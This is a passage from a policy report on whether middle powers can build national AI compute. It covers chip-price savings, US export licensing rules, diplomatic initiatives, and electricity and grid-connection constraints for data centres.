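A developer also pays staff, so a price cut saves a smaller percentage of its budget than of a data centre's. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on research compute, $2.7 billion on inference (running finished models for customers), and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Compute was $6.8 billion, or 70 percent of the total. If half-price chips had reduced the cost of this compute by 21 percent, Anthropic would have saved about $1.4 billion, or 15 percent of its spending.

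A national laboratory with no customers could leave inference out of its budget. If its other spending matched Anthropic's, the budget would be $7 billion and the price cut would save about $860 million, or 12 percent. The laboratory would probably spend less than Anthropic's $2.9 billion on things other than compute, since some of that must have gone on selling products. Compute would then be a larger share of the budget, and the percentage saved would rise towards 21.

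Epoch AI had to piece its estimate together from press reports. For example, it derived the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue. A later account of Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock-market listing gives higher totals. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026), citing Reuters, reports operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI started from a projected loss before depreciation, which may explain part of the difference. The compute figures are fairly close, but other costs are much higher in the prospectus, so compute falls to 58 percent of the total and the saving to 12 percent.

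Newer figures point the same way. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies. Its revenue and operating loss imply total operating expenses of about $34.5 billion. A developer could also be much smaller than Anthropic, so the two Chinese companies that listed in January 2026 are worth including:

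| Developer | Period | Total spending | Compute share | Saving from half-price chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2025 | $9.7 billion | 70% | 15% |
| Anthropic (draft prospectus) | 2025 | $12.65 billion | 58% | 12% |
| Anthropic | January–September 2026 | $34.5 billion | 55% | 11% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $314 million | 57% | 12% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $312 million | 62% | 13% |

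The percentages are surprisingly similar given how much the companies differ in size. MiniMax and Z.ai are closer to the scale most middle powers could fund, and neither would have cut its spending by more than about an eighth. These companies rent much of their computing, so all the savings in the table depend on data centre owners passing on the full benefit of cheaper chips, which is a generous assumption.

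### How long the equipment lasts

The yearly cost depends heavily on how soon the owner replaces the equipment. Epoch AI calculates that its one-gigawatt site would cost about $13 billion a year if servers and networking lasted three years, and about $7 billion if they lasted seven. Buildings and running costs stay at about $2.7 billion, so we can work out what half-price chips would save in each case:

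| Life of servers and networking | Yearly cost | Chips' part of it | Saving from half-price chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $13 billion | $6.3 billion | $3.2 billion (24%) |
| Epoch AI's main case | $8.5 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.8 billion (21%) |
| Seven years | $7 billion | $2.6 billion | $1.3 billion (19%) |

A chip price cut saves about the same percentage however long a country keeps its equipment, but the yearly cost nearly doubles if the country replaces the equipment after three years instead of seven. A country that bought chips at half price and replaced them after three years would pay about $9.8 billion a year, more than the $8.5 billion it would pay for full-price chips kept for the usual time. Keeping equipment for seven years saves $1.5 billion a year, almost as much as halving the price of chips, and a country can do it without anyone's permission.

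Whether this is a good idea depends on what the country wants the chips for. Seven-year-old chips can run a ministry's translation service well, but they would be a burden to a laboratory that wants to follow the frontier, because newer chips would make far better use of the same power and space. So the governments with the most ambitious plans are likely to have the highest yearly costs for the same equipment.

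Falling prices can shorten the useful life of chips. If a country buys at today's price and the price halves a year later, its competitors can offer the same computing for less, and its chips lose much of their resale value. A country that expects prices to fall therefore has reason to be careful about large purchases, and perhaps to rent for a while.

Lowering the cost of capital, r, from 9 percent to 4 would also cut the site's annual cost by about 15 percent, to about $7.3 billion, if equipment lives stayed the same. A government whose credit rating lets it borrow cheaply may therefore save almost as much as it would from half-price chips.

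### Rental prices and waiting lists

Many national programmes would rent chips from cloud companies instead of buying them. When Nvidia lowers its prices, the cloud companies gain first. Their customers may pay no less if many others want the same capacity.

Suppose a cloud company spends $1.50 an hour to provide a chip and rents it out for $2. Half-price chips would reduce the company's cost by 21 percent, to about $1.19. If competition forced it to pass on the whole 31-cent saving, the rent would fall by 16 percent, to $1.69. But if its chips were fully booked and other customers were willing to pay $2, the company could still charge $2 and keep the saving.

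The second outcome looks more likely at the moment, because rents have risen in 2026 and even the largest customers pay extra for capacity at short notice. Sacra reports that Anthropic attributed a fall in its third-quarter profit margin mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. A government that needs a cluster for three months, for a single training run, would be renting in the same expensive short-term market.

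A lower price also wouldn't increase the supply of chips, because the shortage is in manufacturing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit. If Nvidia halved its prices tomorrow, the supply of both would stay the same while more customers wanted chips, so the waiting list would grow.

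Demand already exceeded supply at full price. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the biggest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year and still could not buy enough computing to meet demand. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers have since risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, which suggests that Nvidia expects to sell everything it can get made.

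Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the second quarter's total. This growth in supply could eventually lower prices and waiting times, but large developers have reserved much of the output. Anthropic alone has about $161.2 billion of equipment leases tied to Broadcom, according to Dina. A middle power that wants these chips would have to wait behind customers of that size or rent from one of them.

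### A buyer who is short only of money

Saving a fifth could still decide whether a country gets a data centre. At Epoch AI's rate, a 100 MW data centre would cost about $850 million a year, and half-price chips would bring this down to about $670 million. A government with a licence, a grid connection, a delivery date and a budget of $700 million a year could afford it only at the lower price.

A country that could already afford the site could spend the $180 million it saves each year on something else. Z.ai's staff cost $72 million in the first half of 2025, or about $144 million a year at that rate, so the saving on one 100 MW site would more than cover the payroll of a company that builds competitive open-weight models. For a laboratory that has enough chips but too few good engineers, money for hiring may be the most useful result of a price cut.

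Smaller programmes would save less money in total and might pay more per megawatt before any price cut. Epoch AI's earlier model, for a 100 MW site with older chips, estimated $10.8 million per megawatt a year. Some of the difference from $8.5 million reflects newer equipment and updated prices, so it doesn't show how much more a site costs because it is small. Even at the lower rate, a government with $200 million a year can pay for only about 24 MW, and half-price chips would raise this to 30 MW. Running 100 MW would still cost more than three times its budget after the price cut.

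## Check whether the chips can be licensed

A government that can afford advanced AI chips may still need US permission to buy them, even though TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system. Only chips covered by American law can require a licence, and whether a particular sale does depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what (BIS, 2022).

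### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Most countries control only goods that leave their own territory, but the United States' foreign direct product rule also covers some goods made abroad. It applies to an item that is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that comes from a factory whose major equipment is such a product. TSMC relies on American machines, and chip designers rely on American design software, so the rule covers the leading AI chips. An Nvidia chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Brazil can therefore need an American licence.

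The rule has several versions, each with a product scope and a country scope set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. The version for advanced computing has a worldwide country scope, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Morrison Foerster. The US government can add a new version quickly. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* reports that BIS announced the versions for Russia and Belarus less than 24 hours after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine.

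BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest category starts at 4,800, and Compute Law Blog lists Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 and AMD's MI300X and MI325X as well above that. Even Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992, so a country can't avoid the controls by buying chips one or two generations old.

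### The caps that never took effect

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for these chips worldwide. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States' 18 closest allies could have bought chips almost freely, while China and other states under American arms embargoes would have stayed barred from buying them. Every other country would have had a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100s, although data centre operators could have exceeded it with special approval. Most middle powers were in this capped group, including India, Brazil, the Gulf states and Poland, but Germany and France were in the top tier.

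Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS objected that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks. But BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, governments planning data centres knew the caps were gone but not what would replace them.

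### Who needs a licence now

The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It has no worldwide licence requirement and no tiers. It keeps the older requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. China is in D:5, the arms-embargo group. The Gulf states are in D:4, which the bureau drew up over missile technology, though the US government has since licensed large sales to Emirati and Saudi buyers.

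| Buyer or use | Licence needed for advanced chips? |
|---|---|
| A government or local company in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 | Yes, apart from a few close US allies |
| A government or local company in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Yes |
| A US-headquartered company building in one of those five countries | No, if the seller reports the transaction |
| A company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country | Yes |
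| A data centre anywhere that supplies a lot of computing power to such companies | Yes |
| Other buyers in Japan, South Korea, India or most of the EU | No, at present |

In these five countries, it is now easier to host an American company's chips than to own chips, because of the exemption for American companies. Microsoft or Amazon can fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian state company that wants the same chips for a national laboratory has to apply for one.

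BIS justifies the additions by a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips sold there might end up in Chinese hands. It has not explained why it grouped Brazil with four South-East Asian trading hubs. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the reason may be a project under construction at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data centre. If so, one foreign company's plans have changed the terms for every Brazilian buyer, including the government.

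A country in the last row of the table can't count on staying there. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Commerce Department has also said it may impose new licence requirements or import restrictions on governments that tolerate evasion. A data centre takes years to build and fill, so a government that needs no licence when it starts building may need one by the time it orders its second batch of chips.

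The rules may change again soon. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027. It has also paused, until January 10, a separate rule that would extend its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). If the pause ends, a national project will have to check much more closely who owns its contractors. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), so politics will probably affect the outcome as much as technical advice.

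### What Washington can ask for in return

Sellers of the most advanced chips have to submit purchase orders with their licence applications, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. A government therefore has to choose its chips and agree on a purchase before it knows whether Washington will approve. If the decision takes six months, the data centre may stand empty, and if Washington refuses, the government has to find another use for the site.

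Chip export licences often come with security conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made approved data centres meet baseline security requirements, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Older rules, which still apply to high-performance computers bound for certain countries, require the user to sign a security plan. A serious laboratory would want guards, access logs and protection against theft anyway, so most of this costs little extra. The conditions are harder to meet for a project that relies on universities, where many visiting researchers expect to log in from wherever they are.

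Limits on Chinese ties can be more burdensome. Guidance issued in May by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirms that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence even if it operates outside China. A national project with a Chinese co-owner would therefore face a much harder application. Until November, however, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had taken the position in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export.

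The new rule largely closes that route. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is only about 760 H100s, or 1.5 percent of a 50,000-chip cluster. Operators can't get round the limit by spreading customers across sites, because BIS adds up data centres that work together as one system. The limit also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

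BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, but not the training of general-purpose models. For a national laboratory, this restriction is mainly a financial problem. A government may plan to rent out half its data centre to help fund research on the other half, and Chinese AI companies would be natural customers. Without a licence to serve them, it has to find other customers or pay more itself. It must also check who ultimately owns each large customer.

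Some conditions still apply after the chips are delivered. In a country that needs licences, BIS also controls transfers between local owners. If a contractor there failed and the government wanted to move the contractor's chips to a university, it might have to apply for another licence. Reporting gives the US government a record of how many chips are in a country and who has them, which would make later restrictions easier to enforce.

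Washington can also ask for investment in the United States, a condition the Emirates accepted in 2025. A rich state may profit from this, since an American data centre can earn a return. But a government that had to match each dollar it spent at home with another in America would need to raise twice as much money at the start. Half-price chips cut a data centre's yearly cost by only about a fifth, so a matching requirement could easily outweigh the saving.

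### Another supplier, or someone else's chips

Governments that dislike depending on Nvidia often look to AMD or Google. Competition from them could lower prices and perhaps shorten waiting times, but it doesn't remove the need for a licence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets its thresholds by performance, whatever the brand. When BIS relaxed its policy on some sales to China in January 2026, it named both Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below the new limit (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Google's 2025 Ironwood TPU has a peak of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,900, more than twice the H100's.

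Designing its own chips doesn't solve the problem for a country either, because it would still need a factory to make them. Factories have to presume that an advanced chip falls into the strictest category unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule gives them fewer ways to show it when the designer is in a country that needs licences. A Brazilian design made in Taiwan could therefore need a licence from the same bureau as an order for Nvidia chips. Chinese chips also carry a legal risk, since BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export rules.

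Renting chips abroad is a more promising way round a refusal. Most foreign customers can still rent them through cloud services without an export licence, because the new restrictions concern companies from China and other D:5 countries. A Brazilian laboratory could rent a large cluster in Texas or Sweden, if it could find one in the current shortage, then train its model and take the finished weights home. A country that is refused a licence may therefore still be able to train a model, but not to own the chips and keep them on its own soil, which was the aim of many governments.

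### When Washington restricted the models themselves

In June 2026, the Commerce Department extended export controls to AI models. It directed Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The reported reason was that the models could find serious weaknesses in software. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and that their contracts gave them no remedy.

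Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, according to Winter-Levy and co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment. The US government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing its newest model, GPT-5.6. It later lifted the restrictions on both companies.

Such controls may still be workable despite the reversal. Anthropic's difficulty was practical, and companies can build systems to verify nationality. Washington would probably hesitate to repeat a ban that also cuts off American customers, because that is expensive, but its legal power seems to be intact. The AI Diffusion Rule had created a control on the weights of advanced models, but BIS never enforced it. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not do so, and deleted the control in November 2026. The June directive came between those dates, so Washington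 evidently did not need that control to act.

If Washington stops licensing chips to a country, the ones already installed keep working, and it may be several years before they are badly outdated. But the country can lose access to a hosted model within a day, which could also end a distillation project halfway through. This gives governments a reason to own chips, even if they use them only to run open-weight models.

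### Pax Silica and the price of good standing

Governments can try to secure their supply through diplomacy. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, covering minerals, chips, computing infrastructure and models. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, according to Brookings. The EU joined in late June, after France initially opposed it.

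Signing the declaration may earn a government goodwill, but it doesn't guarantee licence-free chips. Singapore signed in December 2025, and eleven months later BIS put it on the list of five countries with new licence requirements.

Membership may also come with obligations. On August 14, 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of a related American statement on AI. According to the draft, countries that sign Pax Silica can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target appears to be the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both.

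The draft doesn't name China, so Brookings worries that its wording could also cover an independent project among middle powers, such as a shared training run by Europe, Japan and South Korea. Brookings thinks Washington might respond by threatening licence conditions on advanced chips. That would matter even to countries that need no licence today, such as Japan, whose planned national cluster will use Nvidia chips.

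The letter is weak evidence of actual policy. The draft has no date, Reuters could not establish whether anyone would send it, and the State Department declined to comment. Middle powers also have some leverage, since American companies depend on European chipmaking machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory. A government planning a joint project would still be wise to ask Washington about it before ordering the chips.

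### A study in which export controls did not bind

Some national models are too small for these rules to matter much. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) examines whether Brazil and Mexico could each train a useful model of their own. It assumes a training run of 3×10^24 FLOP, similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2024. It compares H100s with older A100s and a 90-day run with a 150-day one, then checks each combination against limits on chips, electricity and money.

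For the export limit, the study used the AI Diffusion Rule's cap of 50,000 chips per country. Its largest cluster had about 2,200 A100s and its smallest about 350 H100s, so the study concluded that export controls were "formally non-binding". By the study's own formula, the smallest cluster should be even smaller, because 350 H100s would finish in 90 days and a 150-day run would need only about 210. Either way, all the clusters were far below the cap. The estimated cost was $8 million to $14 million with H100s and $19 million to $33 million with A100s.

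This is good evidence that a middle-income country doesn't need a huge allocation of chips to train a useful model, but the study explicitly excludes frontier models. It also assumes the chips run at 55 percent of their peak speed, well above the 15 to 35 percent that Denain and Wu consider plausible, and it counts only the final training run.

The law has also changed since the study appeared. Mexico is not on the new list, so a Mexican buyer with no Chinese ties faces neither a cap nor a licence requirement. A Brazilian buyer now needs a licence even for a few hundred H100s. BIS may well approve an order that small, but its size no longer guarantees approval. Choosing A100s wouldn't help, since they are also above the threshold.

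The old cap would have been a serious constraint on training a frontier model. The 10^26 FLOP run priced earlier is 33 times the size of the one in the study. It would take about 43,000 H100s for 90 days, nearly the whole national allowance, which the laboratory would have had to share with every other company and institution in the country. If final runs make up 10 to 23 percent of research compute, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the whole programme would need roughly 47,000 to 111,000 H100s running all year.

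A fast follower could have started comfortably within the cap. At $2 per chip-hour, the $150 million to $200 million a year that MiniMax and Z.ai spent on research compute would pay for about 9,000 to 11,000 H100s running all year. But if the follower had to triple its computing every year to keep up with the leaders, it would need about 77,000 to 103,000 by the third year. The caps are gone, but a follower in a country that needs licences still has to get US approval for a larger order each year, and one refusal could leave it permanently behind.

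## Check electricity and grid connections

A country that has chips and a licence for them still has to power them. Even expensive electricity costs little compared with the chips, but getting a grid connection can take longer than building the data centre.

### The price of electricity

Chatham House argues that the cost of energy "can make or break" commercial AI deployment. We can check this with Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre, which costs $8.5 billion a year in total. Its computing equipment can draw 1 GW and on average draws 71 percent of that. Cooling and electrical losses add another 14 percent:

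yearly use = 1 GW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 terawatt-hours (TWh)

A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours (kWh). Epoch AI uses a price of 8.34 cents per kWh, an average of American industrial prices weighted towards the states with the most data centre projects. At that price the electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the total.

*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts industrial electricity at as little as 6 cents in states such as Texas and Louisiana and at an average of 15 cents in the European Union.

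| Price per kWh | Yearly electricity bill | Change in total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cents (cheapest American states) | $425 million | −2% |
| 8.34 cents (Epoch AI's average) | $590 million | – |
| 15 cents (EU industrial average) | $1.06 billion | +6% |
| 16.7 cents (double Epoch AI's average) | $1.18 billion | +7% |
| 33 cents (four times the average) | $2.37 billion | +21% |

The last row shows how expensive electricity would have to be to cancel the saving from half-price chips. The ordinary price difference between Texas and Europe isn't large enough to be an obstacle, but a tariff that high would be. Some governments are already testing how much they can charge data centres. Spencer and Singh report that Hydro-Québec, the Canadian province's power company, has proposed charging data centres above 5 MW about twice what large consumers pay now. Chatham House's claim is more convincing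 for companies that sell AI services at thin margins than for a national laboratory.

### From a field to a live connection

A data centre developer first secures a site and permission to build on it, then asks the grid operator for a connection of a certain size. The operator studies whether its lines and power stations can handle the extra load, and what it would have to upgrade. If the operator approves the connection, somebody builds a substation, which needs transformers to step the high voltage of the transmission lines down to a level the site can use. The region may also need new power stations, and sometimes new transmission lines to reach them. The operator can switch on the site's supply only when this work is finished.

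According to Spencer and Singh, a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. Transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines about five, while developers can build the data centre itself in one to two years. Some of these steps can overlap. For example, a developer can order transformers before the grid study is finished, but if the study goes badly, it will have nowhere to install them.

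British projects wait up to eight years for a grid connection, according to Wired-Gov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026). The IEA estimated in 2025 that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of the data centre capacity that companies planned to build worldwide by 2030.

American construction times aren't directly comparable to a middle power's eight-year queue for a grid connection. Epoch AI found in November 2025 that the largest campuses take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power, although some of those dates were forecasts. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show land clearing or building work, so the figures exclude any earlier wait for a connection. The sample also leaves out projects that never got power.

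Even these builders run late. Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass 1 GW of total power by July 2026. By November 2026, three probably had. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Prometheus site had only 676 MW of computing equipment, which comes to less than 1 GW of total power even with a generous allowance for cooling. Microsoft's site near Atlanta had even less computing equipment.

### Why the queues are so long

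Many of the projects ahead of a national laboratory in the queue for a grid connection will never be built. *Curate* (2026), a set of proposals from the British energy regulator Ofgem, reports that requests for new connections grew from 41 GW to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025. Data centres account for about 73 GW of this, more than Great Britain's peak demand of 45 GW. Building them all would cost about £693 billion, or 23 percent of annual national income.

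Ofgem blames the incentives, because joining the queue costs very little and land with planning permission and a grid connection is worth far more than land without them. A property developer can therefore hold places for several sites and make a good return by selling one. Owners of at least 9 GW of planned battery projects switched their connection requests to data centres in little more than a year. Texas has the same problem on a larger scale. Requests from large users there exceeded 230 GW in January 2026, compared with a record peak demand of 85 GW.

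Regulators are trying to remove speculative projects from the queue for grid connections. Britain's Ofgem proposes that data centres above 40 MW pay a deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per MW, refundable once they are connected. A serious public project could afford this, but a ministry that announces sites before funding them might struggle to. Finland has gone further. *Finland strips big data centers of automatic grid priority* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the country has dropped first-come, first-served connections, and that data centres of 10 MW or more go to the back of the queue unless they generate power locally.

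In June 2026, the American regulator FERC ordered six grid operators to speed up connections for data centres and other large users. *FERC fast-tracks data centre grid connections* (Stan, 2026) points out that faster connections don't produce more electricity. On the day of the order, the US government spent $765 million to end leases for offshore wind farms that could have supplied more.

A government has more power over grid connections than over export licences, because it sets the rules for its own connection queue. The British government is considering new legal powers to identify strategically important projects, and Singapore allocates data centre capacity in rounds. Moving a national laboratory to the front of the queue won't make a transformer arrive sooner, but it could save years of waiting behind projects that have no customers. The government would also have to choose between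 the laboratory and American cloud companies, which can probably pay more for the same connection.

### What it costs to keep chips waiting

Chips lose value while they wait for power because better ones keep arriving. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while computing capacity, as noted earlier, has doubled every seven. This implies that the largest sites get about 40 percent more computing from each megawatt every year. A country that stores its chips for two years would then fill its scarce grid connection with equipment that does about half as much computing as new chips could with the same power.

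By the earlier estimates, servers and networking for a 100 MW data centre cost about $580 million a year, spread over their useful life and starting when they are delivered. The site's electricity costs about $59 million a year, so a delay of just over five weeks after delivery costs as much as a year's electricity.

Cheaper chips reduce this loss but don't remove it. If chips were half the price, the idle equipment would still cost about $400 million a year, because the rest of the servers and the networking would cost the same. The price cut would save $180 million a year, so five or six months of waiting would use up a year's saving.

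Buyers can order the chips later so that they arrive when the power does, but this is hard to time while chips also have waiting lists. Ordering too late risks leaving a powered building empty, but that costs less than having a warehouse full of ageing chips because the order came too early, since chips and other computing equipment make up most of the yearly cost. A contract that lets the buyer postpone delivery or switch to a newer model would be worth paying for.

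### Power for one run and for a programme

The 10^26 FLOP run priced earlier would occupy 50,000 H100s for 78 days. To convert this into megawatts, we need the power each chip uses, including its share of the server. The largest American sites use very roughly 0.9 to 1.3 kW per H100-equivalent, judging by Epoch AI's estimates of their computing capacity and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). H100s are older and less efficient than most of the chips there, so 1.3 kW is the safer figure:

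50,000 chips × 1.3 kW = 65 MW

This is the IT load, the power that the computing equipment draws. The grid connection also has to cover cooling on the hottest day, when Epoch AI assumes the site draws 1.2 to 1.4 times the IT load, so the site needs a connection of about 80 to 90 MW. That is about 0.2 percent of Britain's peak demand, so few middle powers would lack the electricity. Over 78 days at full load, the run would use about 140 million kWh, which would cost $12 million at Epoch AI's price and $21 million at the European average.

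A single training run is also temporary, so a government could borrow or rent an existing data centre for eleven weeks without joining the queue for a grid connection.

A lasting programme can't do this as easily. A programme built around this one run needs 47,000 to 111,000 H100s all year, as calculated in the section on licences. Those chips would need a permanent connection of roughly 75 to 200 MW and use four to ten times as much electricity as the final run alone.

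A follower's power needs will also grow. If it starts with 10,000 H100s, it needs about 13 MW for its computing equipment. If it then triples its computing capacity every year, it will need nine times as much power after two years, or about 117 MW, with the same kind of chip. Newer chips would reduce that figure. OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years while its power capacity grew about tenfold, and at that rate of improvement the follower would need about 65 MW. That is still a fivefold increase in two years, and getting a transformer alone can take three. A follower should therefore start by requesting the connection it will need in its third or fourth year, even though the request may look far too large for a small laboratory.

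To keep pace with the leaders, a country would need far more, since OpenAI alone already had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

### Ways round a slow grid

Generating electricity on site, mostly with natural gas, is the most popular alternative in the United States. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that gas is attractive because it is relatively cheap and its power stations can run all day and are fairly quick to build. But Spencer and Singh think on-site gas may be no faster than waiting for the grid, because turbine makers have orders for years ahead.

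A data centre that runs on its own gas turbines also needs spare ones, because a single turbine is available only 85 to 95 percent of the time and data centres usually aim for at least 99.999 percent. To supply 1 GW reliably, the owner has to install 1.3 to 1.7 GW, so that the remaining turbines can carry the load when some fail or undergo maintenance. If all the turbines depend on one gas pipeline, the owner also needs a second fuel, because a break in the pipeline would stop them all.

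Spencer and Singh estimate that electricity from the less reliable turbines costs 18 to 22 cents per kWh in the United States, and that on-site gas in Europe costs 19 to 30 cents. At 20 cents, our one-gigawatt site would cost about 10 percent more a year than with Epoch AI's grid price, and at 30 cents about 18 percent more. A country that got half-price chips could pay this and still save a little money overall. Paying it could even be cheaper than leaving the chips idle for a year, but getting the turbines is a bigger problem than the price of the electricity.

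Most of these projects are still plans. Spencer and Singh tracked 50 GW of on-site power stations by satellite and found that, in February 2026, three-quarters of that capacity had no visible construction and about 5 percent was complete. The largest data centre to have relied mainly on its own generation, in Tennessee, used more than 400 MW of gas turbines as a stopgap and reduced their use when it got a 150 MW grid connection.

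Batteries can help a data centre manage with a weak grid connection. A grid usually has spare capacity except during a few hours of very high demand, so a grid operator may offer a non-firm connection, which lets it cut the supply during those hours. The data centre can then run on batteries or slow down. Earlier IEA analysis found that if data centres could do this for between 0.1 and 1 percent of the year (about 9 to 88 hours), existing electricity systems could absorb all the new data centres expected by 2035.

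Non-firm access should suit a national laboratory better than most customers. A cloud company that goes offline may owe its clients compensation, but a training run can save its progress and resume later. Losing 1 percent of a 100 MW site's computing time wastes about $8.5 million a year, and waiting an extra year for a firm connection wastes far more. Non-firm access doesn't help if no power line reaches the site.

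AI data centres often need batteries anyway. When thousands of chips start or stop together, their power demand can change faster than a generator can respond. In one case Spencer and Singh describe, demand from a block of training equipment rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, while a quick-starting gas turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output.

Another option is to build beside an existing power station, which can avoid some of the work on long-distance lines. This adds no electricity to the national supply, so other customers have to replace whatever the data centre takes, possibly at a higher price. Ireland increasingly requires large new users to provide their own generating capacity, which addresses this problem at the developer's expense. Small nuclear reactors could eventually provide that capacity, and technology companies have signed preliminary agreements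 for 45 GW of them, but the first are unlikely to run before about 2030.

A country with several small grid connections would find it difficult to divide one training run among them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), a survey of the physical limits on national AI, explains that the chips in a training run repeatedly exchange results and wait for each other before continuing, so a slow link between two cities can leave the chips in both idle. If splitting the run cuts utilisation from 30 to 20 percent, the run needs 50 percent more chip-hours.

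A research programme is much easier to divide between sites than a single training run. Most research compute goes to experiments and synthetic data, and many of these jobs are small enough to run separately. A laboratory could run them at four 20 MW sites and rent one large site for the final training run. This seems the most practical route for a country with a congested grid, though researchers would have to design their largest experiments to fit the smaller sites.

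### How to read an announcement

A headline that promises a "1 GW data centre" leaves out two things: what the gigawatt measures, and how much of it exists.

It may mean the IT load, the total load including cooling, or the capacity of a power station on the site. Epoch AI's peak overheads, and Spencer and Singh's figures for spare turbines, show how much this matters:

| What "1 GW" measures | Power left for computing equipment |
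|---|---|
| IT load | 1,000 MW |
| Total load of the site | 710–830 MW |
| Installed capacity of its own gas turbines | 420–640 MW |

Headlines also tend to lump together power capacity that is announced, permitted, under construction or operating, though only operating capacity can be used for training. An announcement may reflect no more than a politician's intention, and planning approval doesn't guarantee a grid connection. Construction is better evidence because somebody is spending money, but plans can still change. For example, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at its site in Abilene, Texas.

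Even the most advanced sites operate far below their planned capacity. In November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, had 1,037 MW of IT capacity in operation out of a planned 1,925 MW. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Outside estimates of operating capacity are rough. Epoch AI expects its figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time, and it has given two different figures for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, 946 MW and 1,246 MW.

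Ofgem's proposed milestones are a good checklist for telling real projects from speculative ones. Ofgem would ask developers to show a credible customer for the computing power, orders for the electrical equipment that takes longest to deliver, and the money and skills to finish. For a national project, the checklist should also include the grid operator's date for supplying power, the number of megawatts it will supply on that date, and whether it can interrupt that supply.

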